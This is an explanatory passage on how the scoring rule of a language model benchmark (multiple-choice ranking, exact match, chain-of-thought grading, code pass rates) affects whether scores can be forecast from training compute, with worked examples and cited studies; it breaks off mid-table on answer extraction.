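# How the scoring method of a language model benchmark affects whether its scores can be predicted from scale

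## What are the four ways of scoring, and what does it mean to predict a score?

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems, called items, and a rule for scoring a model's behaviour on them. The score is usually the share of items the model gets right. Language models tend to improve with scale, meaning the size of the training run. Their loss, which measures how badly they predict ordinary text, follows scale closely enough for researchers to forecast it. Benchmark scores are less regular. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that as models grow, performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on some. These differences come partly from the skills the benchmarks test and partly from the scoring rule. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski,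 Shidani and colleagues (2025) distinguish four families of scoring rule: ranked classification, exact match, chain-of-thought grading and pass rates for code.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) write in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that engineers want forecasts of scores to judge whether an expensive training run will be worthwhile, and that governments and economists want them for regulation and planning. They also quote OpenAI's view, in its GPT-4 report, that having some sense of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. For example, a developer who expects a dangerous capability can prepare safeguards before the model exists.

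### Loss, compute and the power law

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a stretch of text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. For example, if the model gives the four tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, the probability of the phrase is 0.01. The natural logarithm of that probability, about −4.6, is the log-likelihood of the phrase. The loss per token is the negative of the log-likelihood divided by the number of tokens, which is about 1.15 here.

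In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) averaged this quantity over 1,024-token passages of text held out of training. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in their vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8, and training lowers the loss from there.

The usual measure of scale is compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, in floating-point operations (FLOP). As one token passes forward through a model with N parameters, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. That comes to 6N operations per token, and for a run over D tokens:

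C ≈ 6ND

Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This estimate leaves out some of the computation needed to handle long contexts, which Kaplan and colleagues judged small for the models they mainly studied.

When they plotted loss against compute, they found a power law that held over about eight orders of magnitude. Its exponent was about 0.05, provided that the compute went to a well-chosen model size. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so each tenfold increase takes off about 11%. Later work generally adds a floor, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable for any model. The textbook form in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is

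L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

where L∞ is the floor, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to the data. Subtract the floor and take logarithms of both sides, and the curve becomes a straight line with slope −α. A straight line is easy to extend, which explains much of the appeal of the method. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper behind the Chinchilla scaling law, splits the reducible part in two: L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. One term shrinks as the model grows and the other as the data grow, so the formula also covers runs that divide the same compute differently.

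Loss scales smoothly only under certain conditions. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations, they found no usable law. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated weakly, and it became accurate only with 256. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on larger runs than those used to fit it, and the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. Loss is still more regular than the scores described next.

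### One problem, four scores

Take the arithmetic word problem "A shop has 7 boxes of 12 pencils and sells 30 pencils. How many are left?" The shop starts with 84 pencils, so the answer is 54.

For ranked classification, the benchmark supplies options, say 54, 84, 114 and 42. The model writes nothing. lm-evaluation-harness' *Concepts & Architecture*, the documentation of a widely used scoring program, describes the request: the model computes a log-probability for each option, given the question. Schaeffer and colleagues set out the remaining steps. The program turns each log-likelihood into a probability, drops every continuation that is not an option, rescales the rest so that they sum to 1, and takes the largest as the model's choice. Suppose the numbers for the pencil problem come out like this:

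| Option | Probability among all continuations | Share among the four options |
|---|---|---|
| 54 (correct) | 0.020 | 0.33 |
| 84 | 0.030 | 0.50 |
| 114 | 0.004 | 0.07 |
| 42 | 0.006 | 0.10 |

The choice is 84, so the item scores 0. If the correct option had received a probability of 0.031, the item would have scored 1. The score doesn't reflect the margin between the options or the 94% of the probability that was on other continuations. Random guessing would score 25% on average.

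The way a benchmark ranks the options can change which one comes first. A long option tends to have a lower likelihood than a short one because more probabilities below 1 are multiplied together. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* describes one remedy, which is to divide each option's log-likelihood by its length in bytes. For example, a 2-byte option with a log-likelihood of −4 ranks above a 20-byte option at −10, but per byte the scores are −2 and −0.5, so the longer option ranks first. Some benchmarks also show the model all the options with letters and compare the likelihoods of the letters. Others show only the question and compare the likelihoods of the answer texts, in what researchers call the cloze format.

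Under exact match, the model generates text up to a stop sequence, a program extracts the answer, and the item counts as correct only if the answer equals the reference, "54". "53" and "purple" are equally wrong, and so is "fifty-four" unless the program converts words to digits. The score also ignores how probable the right string was, so a correct answer that had a 45% probability and lost to another answer at 50% is scored the same as one that had no probability at all. The chance level is close to zero because there are so many possible strings. Krajewski and colleagues set it to exactly zero, which is a slight simplification, since a model that answered "2" to every arithmetic problem would occasionally be right.

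Chain-of-thought grading lets the model write out its reasoning before it answers. It might write that 7 times 12 is 84, that 84 minus 30 is 54, and that the answer is 54. In the common version, a program extracts the final number and compares it with the reference, as in exact match. Each token depends on the text before it, so an early slip, such as writing that 7 times 12 is 82, usually leads to a wrong answer. The final-answer score ignores the reasoning, so a faulty derivation that happens to end in 54 gets full credit, while a sound one with a copying error in the last line gets none. Some graders check each step instead. The chance of guessing correctly is again near zero for a free numerical answer, but it returns to 25% if the reasoning ends in a choice among four letters.

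In a programming version of the same problem, the model writes a function that takes the number of boxes, the pencils per box and the pencils sold, and returns the number left. A program then runs the function on several inputs: 7, 12 and 30 should give 54; 1, 10 and 10 should give 0; 3, 5 and 4 should give 11. A function that always returned 54 would pass the first test and fail the other two. The item counts only if every test passes, so the score doesn't show how many tests passed or how close the code was to working. But the model can write the function in any way that works, whereas exact match allows only one answer. The pass rate is the share of problems solved, normally with one attempt at each. The score from guessing is effectively zero, since random text is almost never a working program, though a constant function can pass weak tests of a yes-or-no problem.

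Researchers have converted existing benchmarks from one scoring family to another. In *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a standard set of school-level word problems with written answers, and took the wrong options from the errors of 60 open models. Scores on the two versions correlated strongly across models, and evaluation took as little as a thirtieth of the time. Fraunhofer IIS's *Cheaper AI Evaluation During Training* proposes similar conversions of maths and coding tasks as a rough early signal while a model is still training. A strong correlation means that the two versions rank models in much the same order, but their scores may still rise with scale along different curves. The curves almost certainly differ at the low end, because guessing scores about 25% on the multiple-choice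 version and about zero on the written one.

### Floors, ceilings and S-shaped curves

Loss can keep falling towards its floor as compute increases, but a score can't exceed 1. A model that has learned nothing useful for the task also scores around chance, regardless of how its loss changes. Over a wide enough range of scale, the score curve therefore tends to start flat, climb, and flatten again. A straight line fitted to the climb would eventually forecast a score above 1.

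There are two common ways to draw the S. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use a logistic curve to convert a loss L into an accuracy:

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The constant b sets the lower plateau, a the height of the climb, L₀ its midpoint and k its steepness. (Since accuracy rises as loss falls, k comes out negative.) This conversion is the second half of a two-stage forecast, in which a power law first predicts the loss from compute. Krajewski and colleagues go straight from compute to the score Q, a direct forecast, with a power law for the logarithm of the score:

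−log Q = A / C^α

The formula gives an S-shaped curve. If α is 0.3, ten times the compute halves −log Q. Starting from a −log Q of 4, successive tenfold increases in compute raise the score from 0.02 to 0.14, 0.37, 0.61, 0.78 and 0.88. The gains are small at first, largest in the middle and small again at the end. Krajewski and colleagues chose this form because it matched their measurements. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of plausible sentence endings, the curves bent upwards at low compute and downwards at high compute, which an ordinary power law can't do. One natural explanation is that small models can answer the easy items, only large models can answer the hard ones, and most items are somewhere in between. Krajewski and colleagues leave that link to item difficulty as an open question.

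The formula for Q runs from 0 to 1, so it doesn't suit a four-option test that starts at 0.25. The remedy is to rescale the score:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

With a chance level of 0.25, a raw score of 0.25 becomes 0, a score of 0.40 becomes 0.20, and a perfect score stays at 1. Krajewski and colleagues estimated the chance level, Q_random, by averaging the scores of ten very small models, each trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. The average was 0.53 on PIQA, which has two options, so random guessing would give 0.50. On ARC-Challenge, the harder companion of ARC-Easy, it was 0.215, while random guessing among four options would give 0.25. Small models presumably pick the most ordinary-sounding option instead of guessing at random, and that option is right somewhat more often than chance on PIQA and less often on ARC-Challenge. The choice of chance level matters most for weak models.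 A raw score of 0.60 on PIQA becomes 0.20 with the nominal chance level and 0.15 with the measured one. A score at or below chance becomes zero or negative and has no logarithm. For most benchmarks, Krajewski and colleagues fitted their power law only to models at least five percentage points above chance, since scores closer to chance were also noisier.

Ceilings need similar care, because benchmarks contain mislabelled and ambiguous items that keep even an excellent model's score below 1. When Krajewski and colleagues estimated the ceiling as part of the fit, they got believable values for PIQA (0.903) and HellaSwag (0.912). For WebQS, a set of short factual questions, they got 0.51, which they thought was unlikely to be correct. None of the models in that fit had come close to a perfect score, so the data showed little about where the curve would level off.

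### Three meanings of "predictable"

Claims that a benchmark is or isn't predictable often talk past each other, because the word covers three different achievements.

The weakest sense of predicting a score is fit, which means that a smooth curve passes close to the scores of models researchers have already measured. A close fit is easy to get with enough adjustable constants, and it doesn't guarantee that the curve will predict the next model's score.

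Extrapolation is harder. Researchers fit the curve on small models only, then compare its forecast with a larger model's actual score. The comparison depends on how far the forecast reaches. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves on runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested them on runs up to 6.7 times larger, while some forecasts for GPT-4 reached a thousand times further than the runs they were fitted on. The comparison also depends on what training the large model receives after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) frames the practitioner's question as what score a fixed pretraining budget will yield after further training, when models with similar compute can differ widely.

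Predicting a ranking is different from predicting a score. A developer with 25 candidate training datasets may only need to know which is best at full size, not what score each would give. Magnusson and colleagues use decision accuracy to measure how well small experiments predict this. It is the percentage of all dataset pairs (300 pairs for 25 datasets) for which the small experiments and the large models agree on the better dataset. Random guessing would give about 50%.

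A forecast can rank datasets correctly even when its predicted scores are far off, and it can rank them wrongly when its predicted scores are close. Suppose two datasets lead to large models with scores of 0.52 and 0.50. Forecasts of 0.42 and 0.40 are badly off but choose the right dataset, while forecasts of 0.505 and 0.515 miss by only 0.015 each and choose the wrong one. When candidates are this close, chance can also affect the ranking. Magnusson and colleagues found that accuracy varied across random seeds with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points. The simplest way to rank datasets is to train a model on each at one small size and trust the order, but this can't predict when one dataset's curve will overtake another's at a larger size. The ranking also depends on the training settings for the small runs. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found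 only modest agreement between small and large runs at standard learning rates, and better agreement at much lower ones. On hard reasoning tasks, small models can all have indistinguishable accuracies, as Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) note in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, so there may be no ranking to use.

### How large is a miss?

Studies of extrapolation mostly report one of two averages. Mean absolute error (MAE) averages the gap between forecast and actual score. Mean relative error (MRE) first divides each gap by the actual score. The two can give very different impressions of the same miss:

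| Actual score | Forecast | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 2.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 20% |

Neither MAE nor MRE is the correct measure in general. For someone who wants to know how many more items a model will solve, misses of the same absolute size matter equally. For someone watching a capability that has only begun to appear, it matters that a forecast of 0.08 is a fifth below a true score of 0.10, which MAE doesn't show. MRE can make errors look too small near the ceiling. A forecast of 0.95 for a model that reaches 0.97 has a relative error of about 2%, but it overstates the model's failure rate by two thirds.

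Relative error also makes forecasts look better on tests with a high chance level, which affects any comparison between scoring families. Suppose a model scores 0.30 on a four-option test and the forecast was 0.27. The relative error is 10%. After correction for chance, the actual score is 0.067 and the forecast 0.027, so the relative error is 60%. Guessing adds points to the denominator in ranked classification but not in exact match or code tests.

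The choice between absolute and relative error can change which benchmark appears easier to forecast. In one set of forecasts by Krajewski and colleagues, the absolute error was 0.0186 for ARC-Easy and 0.0154 for LBPP, a set of programming problems on which all their models scored low. LBPP was slightly easier to forecast by absolute error, but its relative error was 13.43%, more than five times the 2.37% for ARC-Easy.

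## Why is accuracy on multiple-choice options harder to predict than the likelihoods behind it?

Ranked classification is the usual way to test pretrained models before any further training. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) explain in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for such tests, that benchmarks requiring written answers or code tend to give less useful signals for small models and early in training. Multiple-choice scores follow scale less smoothly than loss does, even though they are computed directly from log-likelihoods. Some of the irregularity comes from how the test presents the options, and some from comparing the correct option with a few specific wrong ones.

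### Answer texts or option letters

One ARC-Easy question, about which material makes up most of the Earth's core, has the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. In the cloze format, the program compares the likelihoods of the four names after "Answer:". In the letter format, the prompt also lists the options as A to D, and the program compares the likelihoods of the letters.

The cloze format is closer to pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text. OpenAI's researchers introduced it for GPT-3 after finding that the model did much better with it. But the model scores each option without the others in its prompt, so an option such as "none of the above" has nothing to refer to.

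The letter format requires an extra skill, matching an answer to its letter. Gu and colleagues tracked how one model, OLMo-7B-0424, acquired it. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, the model's cloze score gave a useful signal from early in training, while its letter score stayed at chance (25%) until about 400 billion tokens, or about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND rule. The letter score then rose above the cloze score, which levelled off. A researcher who had only letter scores from before that point might have concluded that the model knew nothing about the subjects.

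Gu and colleagues found the same split between models when they tested 15 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters in both formats. On ARC-Challenge, the weakest eight were close to chance with letters but above it in the cloze format. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% in the cloze format, so its error rate was about five times as high in the cloze format. Published scores often don't make the format clear. For example, Llama 3 8B's developer reports a score of 78.6% and a public leaderboard reports 60.2%, both under the name "25-shot ARC-Challenge" (the prompt includes 25 solved examples).

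Forecasting from small models is therefore difficult with either format. Letter scores hold almost no information until the model has learned the format, and cloze scores flatten out well below what a large model can achieve with letters. The *OLMES* standard runs both formats and keeps the better score, as does *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later family of models. This rule makes comparisons between weak and strong models fairer, but it also joins two different curves where they cross. A single S-shaped curve fitted below the crossing cannot predict the bend.

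### Correcting for length

In the cloze format, the program also needs a rule for comparing options of different lengths. Four rules are common. Here P(a|q) is the probability of answer a after question q:

| Rule | Score of an option |
|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | ln P(a\|q) |
| Per token | ln P(a\|q) / number of tokens |
| Per character or byte | ln P(a\|q) / number of characters or bytes |
| Relative to a bare prompt | ln P(a\|q) − ln P(a\|"Answer:") |

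EleutherAI's scoring program reports accuracy under the raw rule as "acc" and under the per-byte rule as "acc_norm". It leaves out the per-token rule because two models that give every string the same likelihood could still get different scores if they split text into tokens differently.

The last rule corrects for unusual wording as well as length. Gu and colleagues give the example of "Whirlpool bath", a phrase a model is less likely to produce than "Bathtub" regardless of the question. Suppose "Bathtub" has a log-likelihood of −5 after the question and −7 after the bare prompt, while "Whirlpool bath" has −9 and −14. The raw rule picks "Bathtub". But the question raises the log-likelihood of "Bathtub" by only 2 and that of "Whirlpool bath" by 5, so the last rule picks "Whirlpool bath".

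No rule is best on every benchmark. For all 15 models, the per-character rule gave the highest accuracy on HellaSwag, and the bare-prompt rule gave the highest on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. On BoolQ, where the only answers are "yes" and "no", dividing by length slightly raised some models' scores because "yes" has one more letter than "no", so the gain doesn't reflect better knowledge of the answers.

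Dividing by length can also over-correct, which unfairly favors long answers. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) found that this happens frequently. It proposes Bayesian accuracy, which starts from an explicit assumption about how likely answers of each length are, then calculates the probability of each option given the model's likelihoods. This method showed less length bias than either standard rule across the benchmarks tested. The choice of rule matters mainly when answers differ in length. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, reports no significant difference between acc and acc_norm when answers were similar in length.

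For forecasting, acc and acc_norm are therefore two different scores with different curves, even for the same models on the same questions. Fixing the format and the length rule removes this ambiguity, but accuracy is still less regular than the likelihoods.

### From likelihood to accuracy, step by step

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for the point at which the regular relationship with scale disappears. They started with the log-likelihood of the correct option on a single item and followed it through each calculation that leads to a score.

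These are the same steps as in the pencil problem. The first gives the correct option's probability over the vocabulary, that is, among all continuations:

p_vocab(correct) = exp(log-likelihood of the correct option)

The second rescales it to a share among the options:

p_options(correct) = p_vocab(correct) / Σᵢ p_vocab(option i)

The last step turns the shares into a score, either accuracy or the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade probability forecasts:

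Brier = Σᵢ (yᵢ − p_options(option i))²

Here yᵢ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A model scores 0, the best possible value, if it puts all its probability on the correct option, and 2 if it puts all of it on one wrong option.

To see what each step does, Schaeffer and colleagues tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, treating each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately. Some families contain models of different sizes, such as the Pythia models they used, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Others consist of checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training. For each item and each family, the researchers calculated the correlation between training compute and the score on that item. A benchmark with a thousand items yields a thousand correlations per family, and the researchers looked at how many were high.

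On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of items had a correlation above 0.75 between compute and the log-likelihood of the correct option. Converting log-likelihoods to probabilities did not change the correlations, because the researchers used a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. When the probabilities were restricted to the answer options, only about 40% of items were still above 0.75. Using the Brier score left the correlations almost unchanged, and using accuracy lowered them further.

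Other benchmarks showed similar patterns. Schaeffer and colleagues summarised each set of correlations with four statistics, including the mean and the median, and checked whether the quantities followed the expected order: likelihood, then the share among the options, then the Brier score, then accuracy. Across benchmarks, model families and statistics, the order held at least 82.4% of the time with Pearson correlation, 85.6% with Spearman and 90.4% with Kendall.

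Correlation is an imperfect measure of predictability, especially at the last step. If only the largest of eight models of increasing size gets an item right, the pattern is orderly, but the rank correlation between compute and accuracy is only 0.58 because the other seven scores are tied at zero. Accuracy would therefore look less predictable than a continuous measure even if the wrong options caused no problems. An item on which a model family steadily gets worse has a correlation of −1 and also fails the 0.75 threshold, although its trend is easy to extend. Ties can't explain the fall from 90% to 40%, though, because the share among the options is continuous. A more serious limitation, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, is that they didn't fit curves to small models and test them on larger ones.

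How much predictability falls at the second step should also depend on the answer format. In the cloze format, the four options together may hold only a small part of the probability, so the correct answer can gain probability without the wrong ones losing any. When the answers are letters, a model that has learned the format puts nearly all its probability on A to D. The correct letter can then gain only if the others lose, so its likelihood depends on the wrong options even before any rescaling. The smooth likelihoods that make forecasting attractive therefore occur mainly in the cloze format.

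### How a wrong option can decide an item

Accuracy on an item depends on a comparison, and compute changes both sides of it. Return to the pencil problem, where 7 boxes of 12 pencils minus 30 leaves 54, and suppose that three models of increasing size give these probabilities:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 (correct) | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| 84 | 0.015 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| 42 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
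| 114 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Log-likelihood of 54 | −3.91 | −3.22 | −2.53 |
| Share of 54 among the options | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of the correct answer, 54, doubles from each model to the next, so its log-likelihood rises in a straight line and the first two values are enough to predict the third. But the chosen answer goes from right to wrong and back to right. The medium model has learned that 7 times 12 is 84 but hasn't yet learned to subtract the 30, so the probability of 84 more than triples and overtakes that of 54. The correct option's share of the total probability of the options stays at exactly 0.40 when the answer changes from right to wrong.

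Schaeffer and colleagues make the same point with a single probability. If a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4, it answers correctly when it splits the remaining 0.6 evenly among the wrong options, but incorrectly when it puts all 0.6 on one of them. With four options, the answer is always right when the correct option's probability is above 0.5 and always wrong when it is below 0.25. Between those values, the result depends on how the model divides the rest. Many items are likely to be in that range when a benchmark is neither far too hard for models nor nearly solved, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

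Wu and Lo (2024) give an example from MMLU in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. The question asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct option is D, from cold to hot without external energy. Models trained with less than about 3 × 10²² FLOP gave D an average probability of 0.18, the lowest of the four options. They gave 0.29 to option C, from hot to cold without external energy, which would be correct if the question didn't contain the word "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation will do worse on this question than one that guesses.

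Scale can also make wrong options more likely because, as a model learns the vocabulary of a subject, it gives higher probability to all the plausible answers to a question, correct or not. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options generally rose together as compute increased, but for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

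### Why the Brier score doesn't restore the trend

Accuracy on a question jumps from 0 to 1 when the correct option overtakes the most likely wrong one, so researchers had suggested using the Brier score, which changes gradually. But the Brier score still depends on the wrong options, because it is calculated only from each option's share of the options' total probability. If a larger model makes all four options ten times as likely, the log-likelihood of the correct one rises by 2.3, but the shares and the Brier score stay the same, so no later calculation can recover the increase from them.

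The Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong options. With four options and a share s for the correct one, the score is lowest, at (4/3)(1 − s)², when the wrong options are equally likely, and highest, at 2(1 − s)², when one wrong option has all the remaining probability. For a share of 0.40, the score can range from 0.48 to 0.72. This is why the small and medium models in the table have the same share but different Brier scores.

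Wu and Lo tried to remove this second problem with a version that treats all wrong options as one, because they saw no reason to reward one way of spreading probability over wrong answers more than another. The score for each item is −(1 − s)², negated so that higher is better. When they applied it to 56 models, scores on a benchmark of Persian-language questions improved smoothly with compute, but MMLU and an arithmetic benchmark still showed a sharp rise after a long flat stretch. Counting answers as right or wrong therefore doesn't fully explain the irregularity on those two benchmarks.

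### Do the shifts average out?

Developers usually want to forecast the score on a whole benchmark, which averages over many items. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, this averaging doesn't cancel out the erratic changes on single items, because accuracy is a nonlinear function of the probabilities, so shifts in probability among the wrong options still affect the average.

This claim can mean two things, and they need different answers. The first is that average probabilities aren't enough to calculate average accuracy, and Schaeffer and colleagues are right about that. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on every item of a four-option benchmark. If each wrong option always gets 0.2, accuracy is 100%. If one wrong option gets 0.6 on each item, accuracy is 0%. But if that option falls in each wrong position equally often, the average probabilities are the same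 as in the first case.

Random flips on individual items can cancel in a benchmark's overall accuracy. Suppose that, between two model sizes, 120 of 1,000 items go from wrong to right and 90 go from right to wrong. Accuracy rises by only three points, although 210 items have changed. If the flips are independent, most of them cancel, and the random part of a benchmark's accuracy has a standard deviation of at most about 1.5 percentage points for the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge and 0.5 points for the 10,042 of HellaSwag. The item-level correlations don't show how much the flips cancel in practice, because they don't measure averages.

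Benchmark-level data show that a good deal does. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used models of up to about 1 billion parameters to forecast the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. They did this once for accuracy, by way of a predicted loss, and once for the likelihood of the correct answer, in bits per byte. That unit is the negative log-likelihood divided by the answer's length in bytes. They also tested how often 150-million-parameter models ranked pairs of training datasets in the same order as 1-billion-parameter models did:

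| Benchmark | Forecast error, accuracy | Forecast error, likelihood | Same ranking, accuracy | Same ranking, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3% | 0.4% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.7% | 2.1% | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| HellaSwag | 1.4% | 1.0% | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SocialIQA | 0.4% | 1.9% | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| PIQA | 0.5% | 1.3% | 73.3% | 72.7% |

On HellaSwag, SocialIQA (questions about social situations) and PIQA, the forecasts of accuracy had relative errors within 1.5%, which would be hard to explain if shifts among wrong options never cancelled. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the likelihood was much easier to forecast. The exceptions in favour of accuracy deserve some caution, partly because PIQA's high chance level makes its relative errors look small. Heineman and colleagues also point out that an error smaller than the random variation between checkpoints is partly luck. On ARC-Challenge,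 for instance, accuracy ranged over 1.7 points, a net change of about 20 questions, in the last 30 checkpoints of training for 1-billion-parameter models.

The likelihood columns also report results on an easier prediction task than the accuracy columns. They show how well small models' likelihoods predict a large model's likelihoods, and a developer who cares about accuracy still has to predict the large model's accuracy from those predicted likelihoods.

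Averaging over several benchmarks can make the curve smoother. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), mean accuracy on five tasks followed a single curve when plotted against validation loss, across models of different sizes and different methods of stretching limited data. The curve fit these results well, but this was not a test of whether it could predict new ones. Two of the five tasks were also not multiple-choice and asked for a missing word or a passage from a text. Individual tasks have been harder to predict. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably, and they think carefully chosen metrics can reduce the irregularity but not eliminate it.

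A shift that many items share doesn't cancel out. Wu and Lo sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. On the hard questions, models first got worse with scale and then better, as one would expect if many of these questions have a tempting wrong answer like the one in the heat example. On the easy questions, models got better, then worse, then better again. While the two groups moved in opposite directions, the overall score stayed flat and hid both trends. It rose sharply once both groups were improving.

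Some of this pattern may come from how the questions were sorted. Wu and Lo defined difficulty by the scores of the models below the jump, so the hardest group contains the questions on which those models did worst. The smallest models presumably spread their probability fairly evenly across the options and can't score very badly, while medium-sized ones can put high probability on a wrong option. Selecting the lowest-scoring questions would then produce some dip and recovery even if the models' errors were partly random. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the scores of another would show how much of the dip is real.

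Magnusson and colleagues tested more directly whether information about wrong options helps prediction. They compared how well several measures, taken on smaller models, predicted which of two datasets would produce the more accurate model at 1 billion parameters. Two of the measures are plain likelihoods: the probability of the correct option and the total probability of all the options. The others, like accuracy, penalise probability on wrong options. They include the correct option's share of the total probability and its margin over the most probable wrong option.

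On five of the ten benchmarks, the plain likelihoods predicted better at small scale. On the other five, the measures were nearly indistinguishable. The total worked about as well as the probability of the correct option, even though it also gives a model credit for making wrong answers likely. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total reflects how much text from the relevant domain the model has seen. Within a factor of ten of the target's compute, accuracy, the share and the margin tended to predict better than the plain likelihoods, whose predictions sometimes got worse. So the probability on the wrong options seems to be mostly noise in models far below the target and useful information in models close to it.

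### Could the wrong options be forecast too?

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for every option of every item and predicting when the correct option will become the most likely. They leave open whether this can be done. Even if each log-likelihood followed a straight line against the logarithm of compute, small errors in the slopes could cause large errors in the prediction. Suppose the correct option's log-likelihood is 0.2 below that of the leading wrong option and rises by 0.70 with every tenfold increase in compute, while the wrong option's rises by 0.60. The gap shrinks by 0.10 per tenfold increase, so it closes after two of them, or at 100 times the compute. If the wrong option's log-likelihood really rises by 0.65, the gap takes four tenfold increases to close, or 10,000 times the compute, so an error of about 8% in one slope changes the predicted compute by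 a factor of 100.

Language models' preferences among wrong options are far from random. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model of which option a language model prefers, with separate terms for its ability and for habits such as favouring a certain position in the list. Knowing which wrong option a model chose, and not only that it was wrong, added 101% to the information each item gave about the model's ability (measured as Fisher information). Ability estimates from the wrong answers alone had a rank correlation of 0.943 with estimates from the full data. But these results describe existing models, and a forecast would need the same preferences to change regularly with scale.

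## How much of the sudden jump in exact-match scores comes from the metric?

Written answers add new sources of irregularity because the model has to produce the answer instead of choosing it from a list. Many of the best-known sudden jumps are in exact-match scores, where small models get almost nothing right and a larger one does well. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether the models themselves improve suddenly or the jumps come only from the scoring method.

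### From generated text to a score

The prompt states the problem, often after a few solved examples that also show the form of the answer. Decoding then turns the model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each position, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. A stop rule ends the text at a given string or after a maximum number of tokens. Finally, a program extracts the answer, normalises it to remove differences that shouldn't matter, and compares it with the reference. *Profile-Then-Reason* (2026) gives the usual definition of the score over n questions:

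EM = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[norm(âᵢ) = norm(aᵢ)]

Here âᵢ is the extracted answer, aᵢ is the reference, and the bracket equals 1 if the two are the same and 0 otherwise. Some benchmarks list several names for the same thing, and a match with any of them counts.

Normalisation differs between benchmarks. A common rule for short factual answers, which *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes, puts everything in lower case, removes punctuation and articles, and collapses spaces. "The Eiffel Tower." then matches "Eiffel Tower", but "It is the Eiffel Tower" still fails because of the extra words. The official rule for GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems, is less forgiving. According to *Shared Stopping Decisions Change Answers in HQQ Cache Quantization* (2026), the program finds the first "####" followed by one space and a number, removes any commas, and compares the result with the reference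 as a string. If the right answer is 6, both "Answer: 6" and "#### $6" can score zero. (Checking whether two different expressions are mathematically equal is a separate problem, which belongs with the grading of reasoning.)

Even a limit on response length can produce a jump in scores that looks like an emergent ability. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave the 1,319 GSM8K test problems to Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and changed only the maximum response length. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 4.85% with 128, 51.55% with 256, 92.04% with 512 and 93.18% with 1,024. The 256-token limit still cut off 59.2% of the responses. The whole rise came from letting the model finish. A tight limit could distort the curve of scores against scale if models of different sizes write solutions of different lengths.

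### Strict and flexible extraction

A strict extraction rule accepts an answer only in a required form, such as a number after "####". A flexible rule accepts more, typically the last number in the text. Verma applied three rules to one stored set of Qwen3-8B's responses:

| Extraction rule | Correct items | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% |
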